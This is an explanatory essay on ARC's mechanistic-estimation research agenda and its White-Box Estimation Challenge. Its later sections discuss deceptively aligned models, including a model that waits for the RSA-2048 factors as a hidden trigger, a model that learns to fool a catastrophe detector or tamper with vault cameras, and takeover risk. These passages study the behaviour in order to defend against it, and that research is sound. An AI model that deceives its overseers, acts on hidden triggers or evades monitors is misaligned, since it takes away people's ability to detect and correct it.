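The disagreement continues partly because the two sides measure success differently. Google DeepMind tests whether a method does better than simple alternatives on a useful task. This test quickly exposed weaknesses in sparse autoencoders that two years of improving their reconstruction scores might not have revealed. But a method can do well on such a task without explaining much. Anthropic's researchers found the 8% rate of misaligned behaviour by running the altered model, and couldn't have calculated it from what they knew about its internals.

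Another measure is how much of the network's performance an explanation preserves. Researchers replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and see how much the loss rises. They often report the "loss recovered", which is 0% if the result is as bad as deleting the activations and 100% if it is as good as leaving them alone. For example, if the original loss is 2, deleting the activations raises it to 12, and using the autoencoder raises it to 2.5, then the loss recovered is 9.5/10, or 95%.

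In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) argued for converting the increase in loss into lost training compute. If training the model with a tenth of the compute would have raised its loss by 0.3, at that rate an increase of 0.5 corresponds to training with about a fiftieth. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer typically made a model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute, so the explanation was missing most of what the extra training had taught the model.

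Nanda replied that this seemed right but that the conversion is difficult, because one rarely knows exactly how a model's loss depends on compute. Even with the conversion, researchers would still have to decide how much error is acceptable. Google DeepMind later made the same complaint about reconstruction scores and wants to judge even ambitious methods by their results on tasks. The neuron experiments avoid part of the problem because they leave the strongest activations unchanged. For the same reason, a small rise in loss shows that most neurons are dispensable for a given token, but not that the descriptions of the others are correct.

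ARC judges explanations by their predictions. Christiano wants estimates derived from a network's internals to agree with experiments as closely as estimates in physics or number theory do. An explanation can't pass this test by preserving a useful direction or imitating activations it doesn't account for. No explanation of a large language model comes close to passing, so developers can't yet use the test to choose between two monitoring tools. It does give ARC the regular feedback that Google DeepMind says ambitious research often lacks. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance its researchers will find out within 6 to 12 months.

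## How research teams divide the work and check it

Christiano's hope that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) could recognise failure within 6 to 12 months depends on people agreeing what failure would look like. Before 2025 they would have found it difficult to agree, because few people fully understood ARC's plans and ARC had no standard for judging its methods. ARC has since turned much of its research into separate estimation problems, where researchers can check whether an algorithm does as well as random sampling. In 2026 it made one of these problems a public contest with $150,000 in prizes.

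### The people at ARC

Christiano returned as ARC's executive director in 2026 and, according to *Returning to ARC*, expected to focus mainly on its research for the next six months. Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research.

ARC's work draws on several fields. The reversible circuits and hardness proofs belong to theoretical computer science, and the experiments on small trained networks belong to machine learning. Winer's background is in statistical physics, which studies systems similar to wide random networks. *Michael Winer (Mike)*, his profile on the website of MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, describes the field as the study of how large numbers of objects that obey simple rules can produce complex behaviour, such as magnetism.

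People also join projects at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) as interns, visitors and outside collaborators. Neyman first came as an intern in 2022 and by 2025 was the lead author of ARC's post introducing the matching sampling principle. Several staff members, visitors and collaborators, including Matolcsi, created AlgZoo.

### Which problems outsiders can take

In the 2026 account of its research by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Winer divides the plan into parts. ARC needs estimators for many kinds of computation, a way to turn a network's structure into advice, a way to handle real-world data, and a definition of good behaviour to train towards. An optional part is mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags outputs that look normal but were produced for unusual internal reasons.

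The estimators are the easiest part of the work to divide among researchers. ARC could ask one academic to extend its work on MLPs to transformers, another to study Turing machines, and a third to study a system from condensed matter physics. Each would work on a type of computation they already know well, and all would aim to match sampling on random examples. Winer says ARC still learns something important from every new type of computation.

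The other parts are harder to delegate. Winer thinks the work on real data has recently become a series of well-defined technical questions, but these still require too much background for outsiders. Defining good behaviour takes a strong understanding of ARC's methods and reasonable knowledge of AI alignment, and few people have both. Nobody has stated mechanistic anomaly detection as a precise conjecture. Winer can't explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

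### An agenda that nobody could write down

A few years earlier, this was true of much more of the agenda. Matolcsi worked at ARC as a theoretical researcher from October 2023 to January 2025 and soon noticed that nobody had written down many of the main questions. Outsiders, including potential job applicants, therefore knew little about the research. Matolcsi volunteered to write public explanations, and ARC supported the idea.

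The explanations never appeared while Matolcsi was at ARC. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu understood the agenda most fully, and Matolcsi repeatedly failed to describe it in a way that sounded right to them. Matolcsi kept postponing the project, hoping to understand their views better, and accepts much of the blame for how little ARC published about its plans. Matolcsi finally published criticisms in 2025, warning that they probably still misrepresented some of what Christiano and Xu believed.

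This is one person's account, but it fits what ARC's researchers have said since. Neyman wrote in November 2025 that ARC was making conceptual and theoretical progress faster than at any time since 2022, mostly because it had adopted a more specific goal. Christiano told Matolcsi in 2026 that ARC's answers to the old questions had become bolder and easier to prove wrong, which should help it succeed or fail sooner.

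### Proofs, experiments and a failed conjecture

ARC checked its algorithm for random MLPs by proof and experiment, and published the code. It also released the AlgZoo networks so that others could test their own explanations.

In December 2026, ARC reported that one of its conjectures was false. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes the conjecture, a stronger version of the matching sampling principle. Under this version, a mechanistic estimator can always do strictly better than sampling by achieving a finite "cumulative squared error". This total is infinite for random sampling, because the squared error after m runs is proportional to 1/m and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. A finite total corresponds to a small, logarithmic speedup.

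ARC found estimators with this advantage for several problems. These include a general form of #3-SAT, with any fixed number of variables in each condition, and estimating the covariance of the output when a series of linear maps acts on the input, even if the maps are chosen to make estimation difficult. But in a direct collaboration between ARC and OpenAI, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture and proved it correct.

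The result doesn't contradict the matching sampling principle, which only requires mechanistic estimates to match sampling. But it rules out one precise form of Christiano's hope that mechanistic estimates always improve faster than empirical ones. ARC could not have failed this clearly when its goals were still vague.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest to improve its algorithms for random MLPs. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says ARC did so because it was confident that people could do much better than its own methods, especially in deep networks, and because it wanted to see how far language models could get on a problem with a clear score. AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine learning contests, ran the contest.

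Entrants wrote a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates each unit's average activation on standard normal inputs. Only the last layer counted towards the score. AIcrowd compared the estimates with averages over roughly a billion runs.

A counting tool called flopscope measured the additions and multiplications each program used, so faster hardware gave no advantage. AIcrowd's *Problem Setup* gives the score for each network as

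score = mean squared error × max(0.1, C/B)

where C is the amount of computation used and B is the budget. Lower scores are better. An error of 10⁻⁶ using half the budget scores 5 × 10⁻⁷. A program that went over budget had its estimates replaced by zeros and got no discount. (AIcrowd's main contest page has 0.5 in place of 0.1, but entrants' published scores follow the 0.1 rule.)

Random sampling gets about the same score regardless of the number of runs, as long as it uses at least a tenth of the budget, because halving the number of runs doubles the mean squared error but halves the multiplier.

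The networks changed from round to round, as AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) announced:

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units per layer | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Budget (operations per network) | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
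| Prizes for the best scores | none | $25,000, $10,000, $5,000 | $50,000, $20,000, $10,000 |
| Prize for the best algorithmic idea | none | $10,000 | $20,000 |

In every round, the budget was enough to run the network on about 65,000 inputs in the ordinary way.

ARC allowed any method, including sampling, but strongly expected the best ones to be mechanistic. AIcrowd reported that the most successful methods in Phase 1 tended instead to be variations of sampling.

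### The entry with 66,048 fixed inputs

In the Phase 1 entry *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) ran every network on the same 66,048 inputs, chosen in advance without looking at any weights. The entry scored 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, about 4.2 times better than the sampling reference of 6.47 × 10⁻⁷.

The method relies on these networks having no biases, so doubling an input doubles every activation and the program only has to average over directions. It also relies on evenly spread directions giving a better average than random ones. Suppose a unit receives points (x, y) on a circle of radius 1 and returns ReLU(x). Its true average is 1/π, or about 0.318. Eight evenly spaced directions, starting with (1, 0), give 0.302, an error of less than 0.02. Eight random directions would typically be off by about 0.14.

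Spreading directions evenly is much harder in 256 dimensions than on a circle. skye_nygaard used a construction from coding theory with 129 groups, each containing 256 perpendicular directions and their opposites. Any two directions from different groups have a dot product of 1/16 or −1/16, so no two groups are closer together than any others. On this set, the average of any polynomial of degree 5 or less is exactly right. A ReLU network isn't a polynomial, so some error remains.

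Running all these inputs took nearly 99% of the budget. skye_nygaard then replaced ordinary matrix multiplication with the Strassen–Winograd method, which splits each matrix into quarters and uses seven smaller multiplications instead of eight. Repeating this at five levels takes 16,807 small multiplications instead of 32,768. On a set of development networks, the fixed inputs had improved the score by a factor of 1.53 over the previous version. The Strassen–Winograd method improved it by another factor of 1.54 and left the error almost unchanged.

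The headline figure of 4.2 combines accuracy and budget use. The entry's mean squared error was about 2.7 times lower than that of sampling with the full budget, and the rest of the improvement came from using only 64% of the budget. The program also returned zeros for the 30 layers between the first and the last, because those layers didn't affect the score.

This method isn't mechanistic by ARC's rule, because it assumes that a network's outputs on 66,048 inputs are representative of its outputs on all the others. If a network behaved strangely only in a narrow range of directions between those inputs, the program could miss it. ARC's simple check for mechanistic methods, whether an algorithm avoids random and pseudorandom sampling, would wrongly classify this method as mechanistic because it contains no randomness.

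*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports a proof by another entrant, kaileh57, that the construction is nearly optimal. For an idealised, infinitely wide network with 32 layers, no fixed set of at most 66,048 inputs with non-negative weights can improve on its error measure by more than about 0.023%. To do much better, a program would have to use the particular network's weights.

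Each of the 129 groups produces its own estimate, and the standard method averages them equally. Entrants found that using the right answers to choose a separate weighting for each network cut the error by a factor of five. But nobody published a way to find a good weighting without the answers. The security engineer jamesrahenry, who finished 133rd of 311 in Phase 1, writes that everything one team tried captured only about 1% of the possible gain.

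### Cumulants in Phase 2

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive, and this worked. 504aldo, a one-person team, published a detailed account of its entry, *Everything we tried*, while the round was still open. The team reported that sampling scored about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ on the new networks, more than 200 times worse than its own cumulant method.

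The latest available standings are from the public leaderboard of 10 September, about five weeks before submissions closed:

| Entry | Mean squared error | Share of budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's example, using means and covariances | 3.93 × 10⁻⁶ | 2% (charged as 10%) | 3.93 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 504aldo, 10th of 139 | 2.13 × 10⁻⁸ | 25% | 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| marius_binner, 1st | 1.71 × 10⁻⁸ | 16% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ |

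AIcrowd awards the prizes after rerunning the selected entries on new networks, so these results are not final. An entrant gave 15 November as the date for announcing the winners.

504aldo began with the factorised version of ARC's algorithm that tracks third-order cumulants. As published, it would have taken 3.7 times the budget, so 504aldo first reorganised the calculation. The largest later gain in accuracy came from the fourth-order cumulants, which take too much computation to track in full. 504aldo noticed that an important part of them was roughly proportional to the covariances, with a different constant for each layer. Using this approximation halved the mean squared error with almost no extra computation.

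504aldo doesn't know why the shortcut works and estimated the constants from eight example networks, so the method combines deduction from the weights with generalisation from other networks. Later improvements barely changed the accuracy but reduced the share of the budget used from about 51% to 25%, partly through the same fast matrix multiplication that skye_nygaard used.

504aldo also published a list of 25 ideas that failed. One reader said this helped them get past a dead end. Another counted 13 exact copies of 504aldo's entry from other accounts. Most entrants were more secretive. As jamesrahenry points out, the prizes for the best scores encouraged people to keep their methods quiet, while the prize for the best algorithmic idea rewarded explaining them. 504aldo could only guess how the leading entries worked.

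### What the contest measured

Without a requirement that methods be mechanistic, the contest measured accuracy per counted operation on random networks of a particular shape, and that shape largely determined which kind of method would win. In a forum thread called *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, jamesrahenry compared an analytic method with sampling on networks of many sizes. The analytic method's typical error was 0.11 times that of sampling on the warm-up networks, 1.04 times on the Phase 1 networks and 0.12 times on the Phase 2 networks. The Phase 2 results therefore support ARC's expectation only for the kind of network it had chosen to favour its approach.

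One of the clearest advances in mechanistic estimation in Phase 1 scored badly on the leaderboard. A team called Puffi adapted a method from cosmology to approximate fourth-order cumulants. According to jamesrahenry's census, this reduced the error in the last layer by 77% compared with ARC's third-order algorithm. It was also more accurate than the full fourth-order algorithm, with about a two-hundredth of the computation. But it was still almost eight times less accurate than the fixed set of inputs on the same networks.

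The Alignment Research Center (ARC) anticipated this problem and offered a separate prize. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC will choose the entry that most improves its understanding, preferring new mechanistic ideas. It is less interested in heavy use of sampling, finely tuned constants or careful performance optimisation, though it would consider a sampling method based on an interesting observation about structure. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so its researchers have to decide by reading the entrants' explanations.

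Even the score was hard to protect, because some entrants tuned their programs to the 50 public test networks. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner noted that one program used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones, which was very unlikely by chance. AIcrowd replied that the prizes would depend only on freshly generated networks.

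Another entrant found that flopscope undercounted one type of operation, which roughly doubled the available compute budget. The entrant used the error, then reported it and declared their own top-ten score invalid. The organisers also removed two leading entries from the public board. Their scores were far better than any published method could explain, and other entrants had already concluded that the scores couldn't be genuine. In Phase 2, AIcrowd banned all substantial computation outside flopscope.

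Compact proofs are a stronger safeguard than the contest's grader because they hold even if the researchers misunderstood the network. The grader measures errors on a sample of networks, and its results depend on counting operations correctly. But it accepts methods that nobody can yet prove anything about, including 504aldo's shortcut, so researchers can experiment much faster.

### Work done by AI

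Language models did a large share of the work in the contest. According to jamesrahenry, nearly all the write-ups from the last week of Phase 1 said that AI agents had run most of the experiments under human direction. One participant, whose report ran to 82 pages, never opened a code editor. Claude wrote every line of 504aldo's program, while 504aldo chose the directions, ran the experiments and decided what to submit.

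This makes the scores easier to trust than the explanations. A grader can measure a program's error regardless of who wrote it, but can't establish whether a description of why the program works is correct. skye_nygaard was unusually clear about this, describing the write-up's account of the method as a personal reading of code that AI agents had largely written and that skye_nygaard had not checked line by line. ARC asked entrants to label any explanation from a language model that they hadn't verified, and warned that it might skip entries that confidently made doubtful claims.

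ARC plans to automate more of its research too. Its researchers already use AI extensively, and in 2026 it advertised for an "automation lead" to build better tools, secure access to models and computing power, and automate ARC's work as quickly as possible. The estimation problems are well suited to this because an AI system can try many algorithms and measure each one against sampling. The parts of the agenda that Winer cannot yet hand to other academics lack a comparable test, so they would be harder to automate this way.

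## Whether explanations can be found at scale, and what they would do for AI safety

The contest used random networks, which nobody had trained to do anything. Christiano's case for ARC concerns the most capable trained networks, and it has three premises:

- Everything a network computes has a good explanation.
- Finding that explanation is not much harder than training the network.
- Developers who have the explanation can predict how the network will behave on inputs unlike its training data, and can train it to behave well there too.

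In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that explanations very likely exist, but that the chance of being able to find them efficiently is less than 50%. He is convinced that if both are true, the result would transform alignment. ARC's most ambitious goals are to find explanations automatically and efficiently for models trained on real-world data, and to use them to answer questions that sampling cannot. He puts the chance that ARC achieves these goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%.

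The argument matters most if current methods fail. Penalising bad behaviour during training may produce a model that still pursues reward but is better at avoiding penalties. A deceptively aligned model, which behaves well in training because this serves other goals later, might look even better, because it has a reason to pass every test. Christiano sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. By "break down" he means that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. He thinks developers would then probably gain only months or years by slowing down.

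When he includes smaller benefits, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would cut the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

### The cost of finding an explanation

Christiano's evidence comes from the history of mathematics and physics. Someone simulates billiard balls and finds that they collect on one side of the table, or expects a search algorithm to work 1% of the time and finds that it works 99% of the time. He says that in essentially every such case, people eventually understood the result well enough for their calculations to agree roughly with the experiment. Mathematicians found and explained thousands of these phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated ones, so perhaps it can also explain them, if researchers learn how to set up the search.

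This history is better evidence that explanations exist than that they are easy to find. Proving that a pattern in a table of numbers continues can take decades, even if someone noticed the pattern in an afternoon. ARC needs only a heuristic argument, which mathematicians often find long before a proof, but its researchers could not find one for the Hadamard conjecture.

The analogy with gradient descent also assumes that a search for explanations has a fixed format to work in and a score that improves gradually as the explanations do. Gradient descent can train a network because developers have both a fixed format for the weights and a loss that falls gradually as the weights improve. ARC has a standard for a finished explanation, that it lets an estimator match sampling, but no general format for describing what training puts into a network.

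How fast the computation needed to explain a network grows matters more than how much a small network needs. Suppose training takes T operations and explaining takes T^1.2. Explaining a small network with T = 10¹⁰ would take 100 times as much computation as training it, which is no obstacle to research. Explaining a large language model with T = 10²⁶ would take about 160,000 times as much, which is more than anyone could run. Christiano says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does.

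ARC compares the work of explaining a network with the work of finding it, and lets the explainer watch the search. Its plan is therefore not a bet that P = NP, as one reader dismissively called it, which would mean that any solution people can check quickly can also be found quickly. Multiplying two large primes is quick, and a person who watches the multiplication knows the primes, while a person who sees only the product may never recover them. ARC therefore wants to follow training from the start instead of analysing finished weights.

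There is little direct evidence so far on whether explanations can be found at scale. ARC's algorithm for random MLPs covers networks before training has added any structure, and people had to analyse the trained networks in AlgZoo by hand. Christiano told a reader that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone.

Christiano has also described a larger test, using a small network that evaluates chess positions. Researchers would first estimate White's chance of winning when both sides move at random, more accurately than they could by playing out games. He expects this step to be manageable. They would then work out from the network's weights how closely its evaluations match the results of those random games. He considers this second step very ambitious, and perhaps halfway to explaining a language model.

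The bet would look doubtful if the minimum compute needed to explain some simple trained network kept growing faster than the compute needed to train it as the network got larger. ARC's formal version is easier to refute because it covers every training algorithm, so one algorithm whose results no method could explain with compute comparable to training would be enough. But a contrived counterexample might have little bearing on gradient descent.

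### Behaviour outside the training data

A small example shows what an explanation could add to training. Suppose the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 1000 · ReLU(x − 5) has only received inputs below 5. Its third unit has never been active, so the weight of 1000 has not affected the loss, and gradient descent on the loss would not change it. The network would have the same loss without that unit.

Suppose the network will be used on normally distributed inputs with a standard deviation of 3. Developers can calculate from the weights that its average output will be about 62, whereas the average absolute value of the inputs is 2.4. The third unit causes the difference. If developers add this estimate to the loss, gradient descent will reduce that unit's weight, even though the network still hasn't received an input above 5.

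Christiano hopes to do the same for a language model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. An ordinary loss depends only on what the model does in training, so it cannot distinguish this model from an honest one. Other researchers try to adjust the data or the training method to make honesty the more likely result. Christiano wants a loss that includes the model's estimated behaviour in situations developers can't stage. He thinks this could work even if capable models always end up "training-gaming", meaning they do whatever training is most likely to reward.

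The example also shows that the weights alone are not enough for the calculation, because someone had to specify the new inputs and decide that the absolute value was the right answer.

### Winer's five ingredients

In the Alignment Research Center's June 2026 account of its plan, Winer lists five ingredients, including both of these requirements. A program would monitor training and turn each new piece of structure into advice. A mechanistic estimator would combine the advice with a description of the inputs to estimate how often the model would do something unacceptable. Developers would then train the model until the estimate was low enough. A definition of good behaviour would determine what counts as unacceptable. The fifth ingredient, mechanistic anomaly detection, is optional.

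Winer handles real inputs by learning their distribution from examples and calculating the rest. Suppose the inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, and the system fails whenever an input exceeds 3. If the true mean is 0, the failure rate is 0.00135. Estimating this rate by counting failures among 1,000 observed inputs gives a typical error of 0.0012, almost as large as the rate itself. Estimating the mean from the same inputs, then calculating the failure rate from the bell curve, gives a typical error of about 0.00014.

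This gain depends on the bell curve being the right shape. If very large inputs are more common than the curve predicts, the calculated rate will be too low no matter how many inputs one observes. Winer says ARC needs some prior assumption about the distribution and has spent very little time on these problems.

Defining good behaviour has received even less attention, and Winer calls it the most neglected part of the agenda. Winer prefers to define it as helping users stay safe and learn about the world, while leaving hard questions for their future selves to judge. The technical difficulty is rewarding the AI for improving the world rather than for persuading users that it has.

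Some people ask Winer whether the plan amounts to training a second model that is known to be honest. Winer considers this loosely correct. Developers would use the explanation to align the original network and then deploy that network, probably because it would be cheaper to run.

### Training against a catastrophe detector

The Alignment Research Center's catastrophe detector shows where the estimates would fit. If C is the detector, whose output is 1 for a catastrophe, M is the model and D is a distribution of inputs, the quantity to control is

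E over x drawn from D [C(M(x))]

One optimiser changes D to raise this average, and another changes M to lower it. This continues until the first optimiser can no longer find a distribution with a worryingly high estimate.

A fast and reliable detector would make most of this unnecessary, because developers could use it to block catastrophic outputs. ARC has therefore often assumed a detector that is reliable but too slow to run on every output. Such a detector could be a weaker, trusted model that spends a long time investigating each of the stronger model's actions.

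The Alignment Research Center identifies two weaknesses in the scheme. Sampling is too slow when catastrophes are rare, the problem mechanistic estimates are meant to solve, and a model smarter than the detector may learn to fool it.

Matolcsi doubts that the estimates will ever be good enough. One of Matolcsi's examples is estimating how likely ChatGPT is, when given ten random words from the dictionary, to write a text of at least 100 words that ends with "I want to kill you". Countless stories could end that way, each very unlikely, and Matolcsi sees no way to add up their probabilities. If the model can also search the internet, the answer depends on what it finds. ARC's usual reply was that its estimates need only be as good as the model's own implicit knowledge of the probabilities. Matolcsi spent a year at ARC trying to understand what that meant and still could not explain it.

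The first optimiser's task is also hard. Matolcsi points out that a person or program has to think of the right kind of input, such as the documents from 2032 in Hilton's example, before knowing that the model would react to it.

### A trigger too rare to train away

A deceptive model could misbehave only after a signal that nobody can produce in advance. In an old example of Christiano's, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number with 617 digits. Nobody knows the factors today, but the model could check them by multiplying. Somebody will probably have enough computing power to find them one day, and an input that contains them could not come from a test run before then.

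If developers included random primes of the right size in their inputs, the chance that any one of them was a factor would be less than one in 10³⁰⁰. Estimating that probability exactly would make no difference to training, because the effect on the loss would be far smaller than the estimator's errors about everything else.

Developers could avoid estimating such a tiny probability by asking how likely the model is to misbehave if its check of the factors succeeds. An estimator might calculate this without having the factors, by treating the check as passed. But developers would first have to know which check to ask about. An explanation might reveal a part of the model that is almost never active but has a large effect when it is, although a large model may have many harmless parts like that.

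According to Matolcsi, ARC accepted that it would need a more sophisticated form of low-probability estimation for such cases and had no proposal for one in early 2025. The example is extreme, and a deceptive model might well use a more ordinary signal. But the example shows that an accurate estimate of the overall probability of catastrophe isn't always a useful training signal.

### A model that can fool the detector

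A more accurate estimate of the average of C(M(x)) does not improve the detector C. If C misses some catastrophes, the average counts them as safe, and training the model to lower that average can teach it to cause the ones C misses.

One of ARC's answers is to keep the overseer as well informed as the model. Suppose a model learns that a chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, and no human knows about the damage. Investigators who relied on human knowledge would approve the chemical. Under Winer's plan, each fact the model learned during training would also enter the advice, so the estimate of catastrophic risk should take the damage into account. This assumes the monitoring captures every important fact.

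Christiano suggests that developers ask about outcomes, as with the chess program, and not about what the model is trying to do. They could ask how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong to people investigating an incident. That probability should rise sharply when a takeover attempt begins. To allow for a model that hides evidence, they could ask what people would find if they shut down all AI systems and investigated at the most damning moment. Christiano thinks answers to such questions would provide most of what developers want but would still be "far from bulletproof".

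Another reader asked why a model couldn't learn to game the explanation the same way it games behavioural tests. Christiano answered that a model can easily make its behaviour in training look right, whereas a loss based on an explanation can penalise the thinking that would lead to bad behaviour elsewhere. He added that ARC would still have to analyse its methods on the assumption that the model is trying to get a low loss for its own purposes.

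Choosing models by their estimated failure rates can make the estimates misleading even if no model has such a purpose. Suppose 1,000 versions of a model all have a true failure rate of 1%, and the estimates are typically off by a tenth of a percentage point. The version with the lowest estimate will appear to have a failure rate of about 0.7%, but it will fail as often as the others. Gradient descent searches far more thoroughly, so it could find weights for which the estimate is badly wrong. Winer therefore says that the estimator must be adversarially robust. ARC's current guarantees for random networks don't cover weights optimised against the estimate.

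### The diamond in the vault

Mechanistic anomaly detection would deal with a fooled detector by checking how a good result came about. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces the idea with a model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report information it holds internally.) The model may predict that the cameras will show a diamond because the diamond will still be there or because somebody will tamper with the cameras, and the footage would look the same in both cases.

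The method starts with a reference set of cases without tampering. An algorithm finds an explanation for why the cameras show a diamond in those cases, and the explanation should involve the diamond staying in the vault. For each new case, the algorithm checks whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction that the cameras will show a diamond, and raises an alarm if it doesn't.

The three-unit network also illustrates this. Suppose the reference inputs run from −6 to 5, so the outputs run from 0 to 6 and always come from one of the first two units. The input 5.0005 gives an output of about 5.5, which is within the normal range, but the first unit supplies only about 5 of this and the third unit supplies the rest. A monitor that checked only outputs would miss this, but one that checked whether the usual explanation still accounted for the output would flag it.

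Mechanistic anomaly detection is attractive because it might detect bad behaviour without anyone knowing exactly what that behaviour looks like, as Filan (2023) said when introducing an interview with ARC's Mark Xu. Winer thinks that, if it worked, it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a route its developers didn't intend. However, ARC has largely set the method aside while it works on explaining why models get a low loss.

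Other researchers have tried simpler versions. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors on a model's internal features to flag cases that differed substantially from those in a training environment. Some detectors were very good on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The researchers think such methods may be useful when the stakes are low but need considerable improvement before anyone relies on them when the stakes are high. These detectors don't use the kind of full explanation that ARC has in mind, so their failures are only weak evidence about whether ARC's version could work.

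### False alarms

New situations also have new explanations. Matolcsi imagines a robber who attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, which never appeared in the reference cases. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the attackers, and the diamond drops back into place. The cameras show a diamond for a very unusual reason, even though the AI has done exactly what its owners wanted. ARC's researchers agreed that something this strange would probably cause a false alarm, but Matolcsi worried that even a new type of drill would cause one.

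Even a low rate of false alarms could be a problem. Suppose one action in a million is a betrayal, and the detector catches every betrayal but also flags one harmless action in a thousand. It would then raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. That is tolerable if the developers can investigate them all, but such a detector is most useful when people can't tell betrayals from harmless actions by investigating.

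A looser definition of "the usual reason" would reduce false alarms but might miss an attack by a deceptively aligned model. Such a model could behave well in training and attack later for the same reason, that each action helped it gain power.

ARC proposes using the fragility of tampering to distinguish it from harmless novelty. If an AI protects the diamond by locking a door and calling a guard, leaving out one of these actions might let the robber succeed, and all the cameras would then show an empty vault. If the AI instead tampers with two cameras, leaving out one action makes the cameras disagree. Predicting what would happen if the AI took only some of its actions could therefore expose the tampering.

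Matolcsi calls this a clever idea and raises several objections:

- A plan with 20 actions has about a million subsets to check, although a good search might not need to check them all.
- If the AI pays someone else to tamper with every camera, leaving out the payment restores all the cameras at once, so they never disagree.
- If a robber tampers with the cameras and the AI defends each one, leaving out half of its defences also makes the cameras disagree, and an honest AI looks guilty.

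According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged the problem of the robber who tampers but had no solution. ARC hoped to handle hired helpers by removing parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan, but Matolcsi never understood how that would work. The explanation of an honest success includes facts such as the strength of gravity, and it's unclear what the cameras should show if one removes gravity.

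### Aims that aren't in the weights

A commenter on *Returning to ARC* doubts that one can find alignment in a model, because they see it as a relation between the model, the people it serves, what those people meant, and what happens as a result. Following an instruction literally can be helpful in one setting and negligent in another, depending on facts that appear in neither the instruction nor the model.

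The commenter compares this to judging whether an employee did what a manager wanted. That requires knowing the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken about something, who else was affected, and whether the employee could have asked. A complete explanation of the employee's brain would not answer these questions.

This is a good reason to doubt that an explanation could define alignment, but ARC doesn't claim that it could. In Winer's plan, people supply the definition of good behaviour separately, and the estimator only predicts how well the model will meet it. The objection is stronger against the plan as a whole, because if people can write down only narrow definitions, developers can get reliable estimates only about narrow matters. Assurance on some of these would still be valuable, and the commenter accepts that explanations could help with questions such as whether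 a system used data it shouldn't have, concealed information, or took an irreversible step without asking for confirmation.

Christiano concedes part of the problem. ARC is now working on purely computational questions, which have exact meanings, and plans to move on to events that people can observe and define. It would then turn to things that nobody has defined well, even something as simple as the presence of a diamond. Christiano would like to define the diamond as whatever causes a certain pattern in what people observe. He has some ideas about why this might work but says they are far from a complete explanation.

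Readers also asked whether the plan would cover models that keep learning after release, or many AI agents that interact over a long time. Developers would presumably need to keep updating the explanation of a model that keeps learning. Another reader warned that a compact explanation of how an AI does something difficult could help people build more efficient AI systems, which would speed up development of the technology ARC wants to make safe.

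### Data that other models wrote

Winer accepts ARC learning facts about the world from samples, because nobody has optimised the world to look good to people, whereas training can optimise a model to do so. Winer notes one exception, data poisoning, in which somebody plants misleading examples in the data.

Text written by AI models is a less deliberate exception. Training also optimised those models to look good to people, so by Winer's own reasoning, samples of their behaviour are not enough to establish what they would do in other cases. Suppose a new model learns partly from transcripts of an older model that behaves well except after a rare signal. If the signal never appears in the transcripts, they will support the conclusion that the older model always behaves well. An estimate for the new model that treated this conclusion as a fact about the world could be wrong in the cases that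 matter.

This also weakens Christiano's distinction between simple facts about data, such as "Obama" following "Barack", and the claim that a model always behaves well, which is about as complicated as the model. When another model wrote the data, an accurate description of its source may have to be as complicated as that model.

Developers could also explain the older model, if they trained it themselves and recorded the process. They couldn't do this for the unknown models whose text was posted on the internet. How much this matters depends on how the new model uses the text. Machine-written arithmetic exercises with correct answers are unlikely to contain anything hidden, but records of another AI agent's behaviour might.

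### Near zero, or one in ten

Matolcsi left ARC because of doubts about its agenda, and in 2025 put the chance that the ambitious version would work at about 0%. Matolcsi recalled that ARC's researchers usually gave 10–20%, and admitted that an estimate near 0% might sound overconfident. Because the stakes are so high, even a small chance of success would have been a reason to stay, so Matolcsi did not want to settle on a small chance merely out of fear of overconfidence.

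Most of Matolcsi's concerns were about how much remained to be invented, but some were about whether parts of the plan were possible. Matolcsi compared ARC to people building a bridge across the Atlantic. The team studying tiny networks was laying bricks in Liverpool, while the team discussing how to use explanations that nobody knew how to write was building the approach road in New York.

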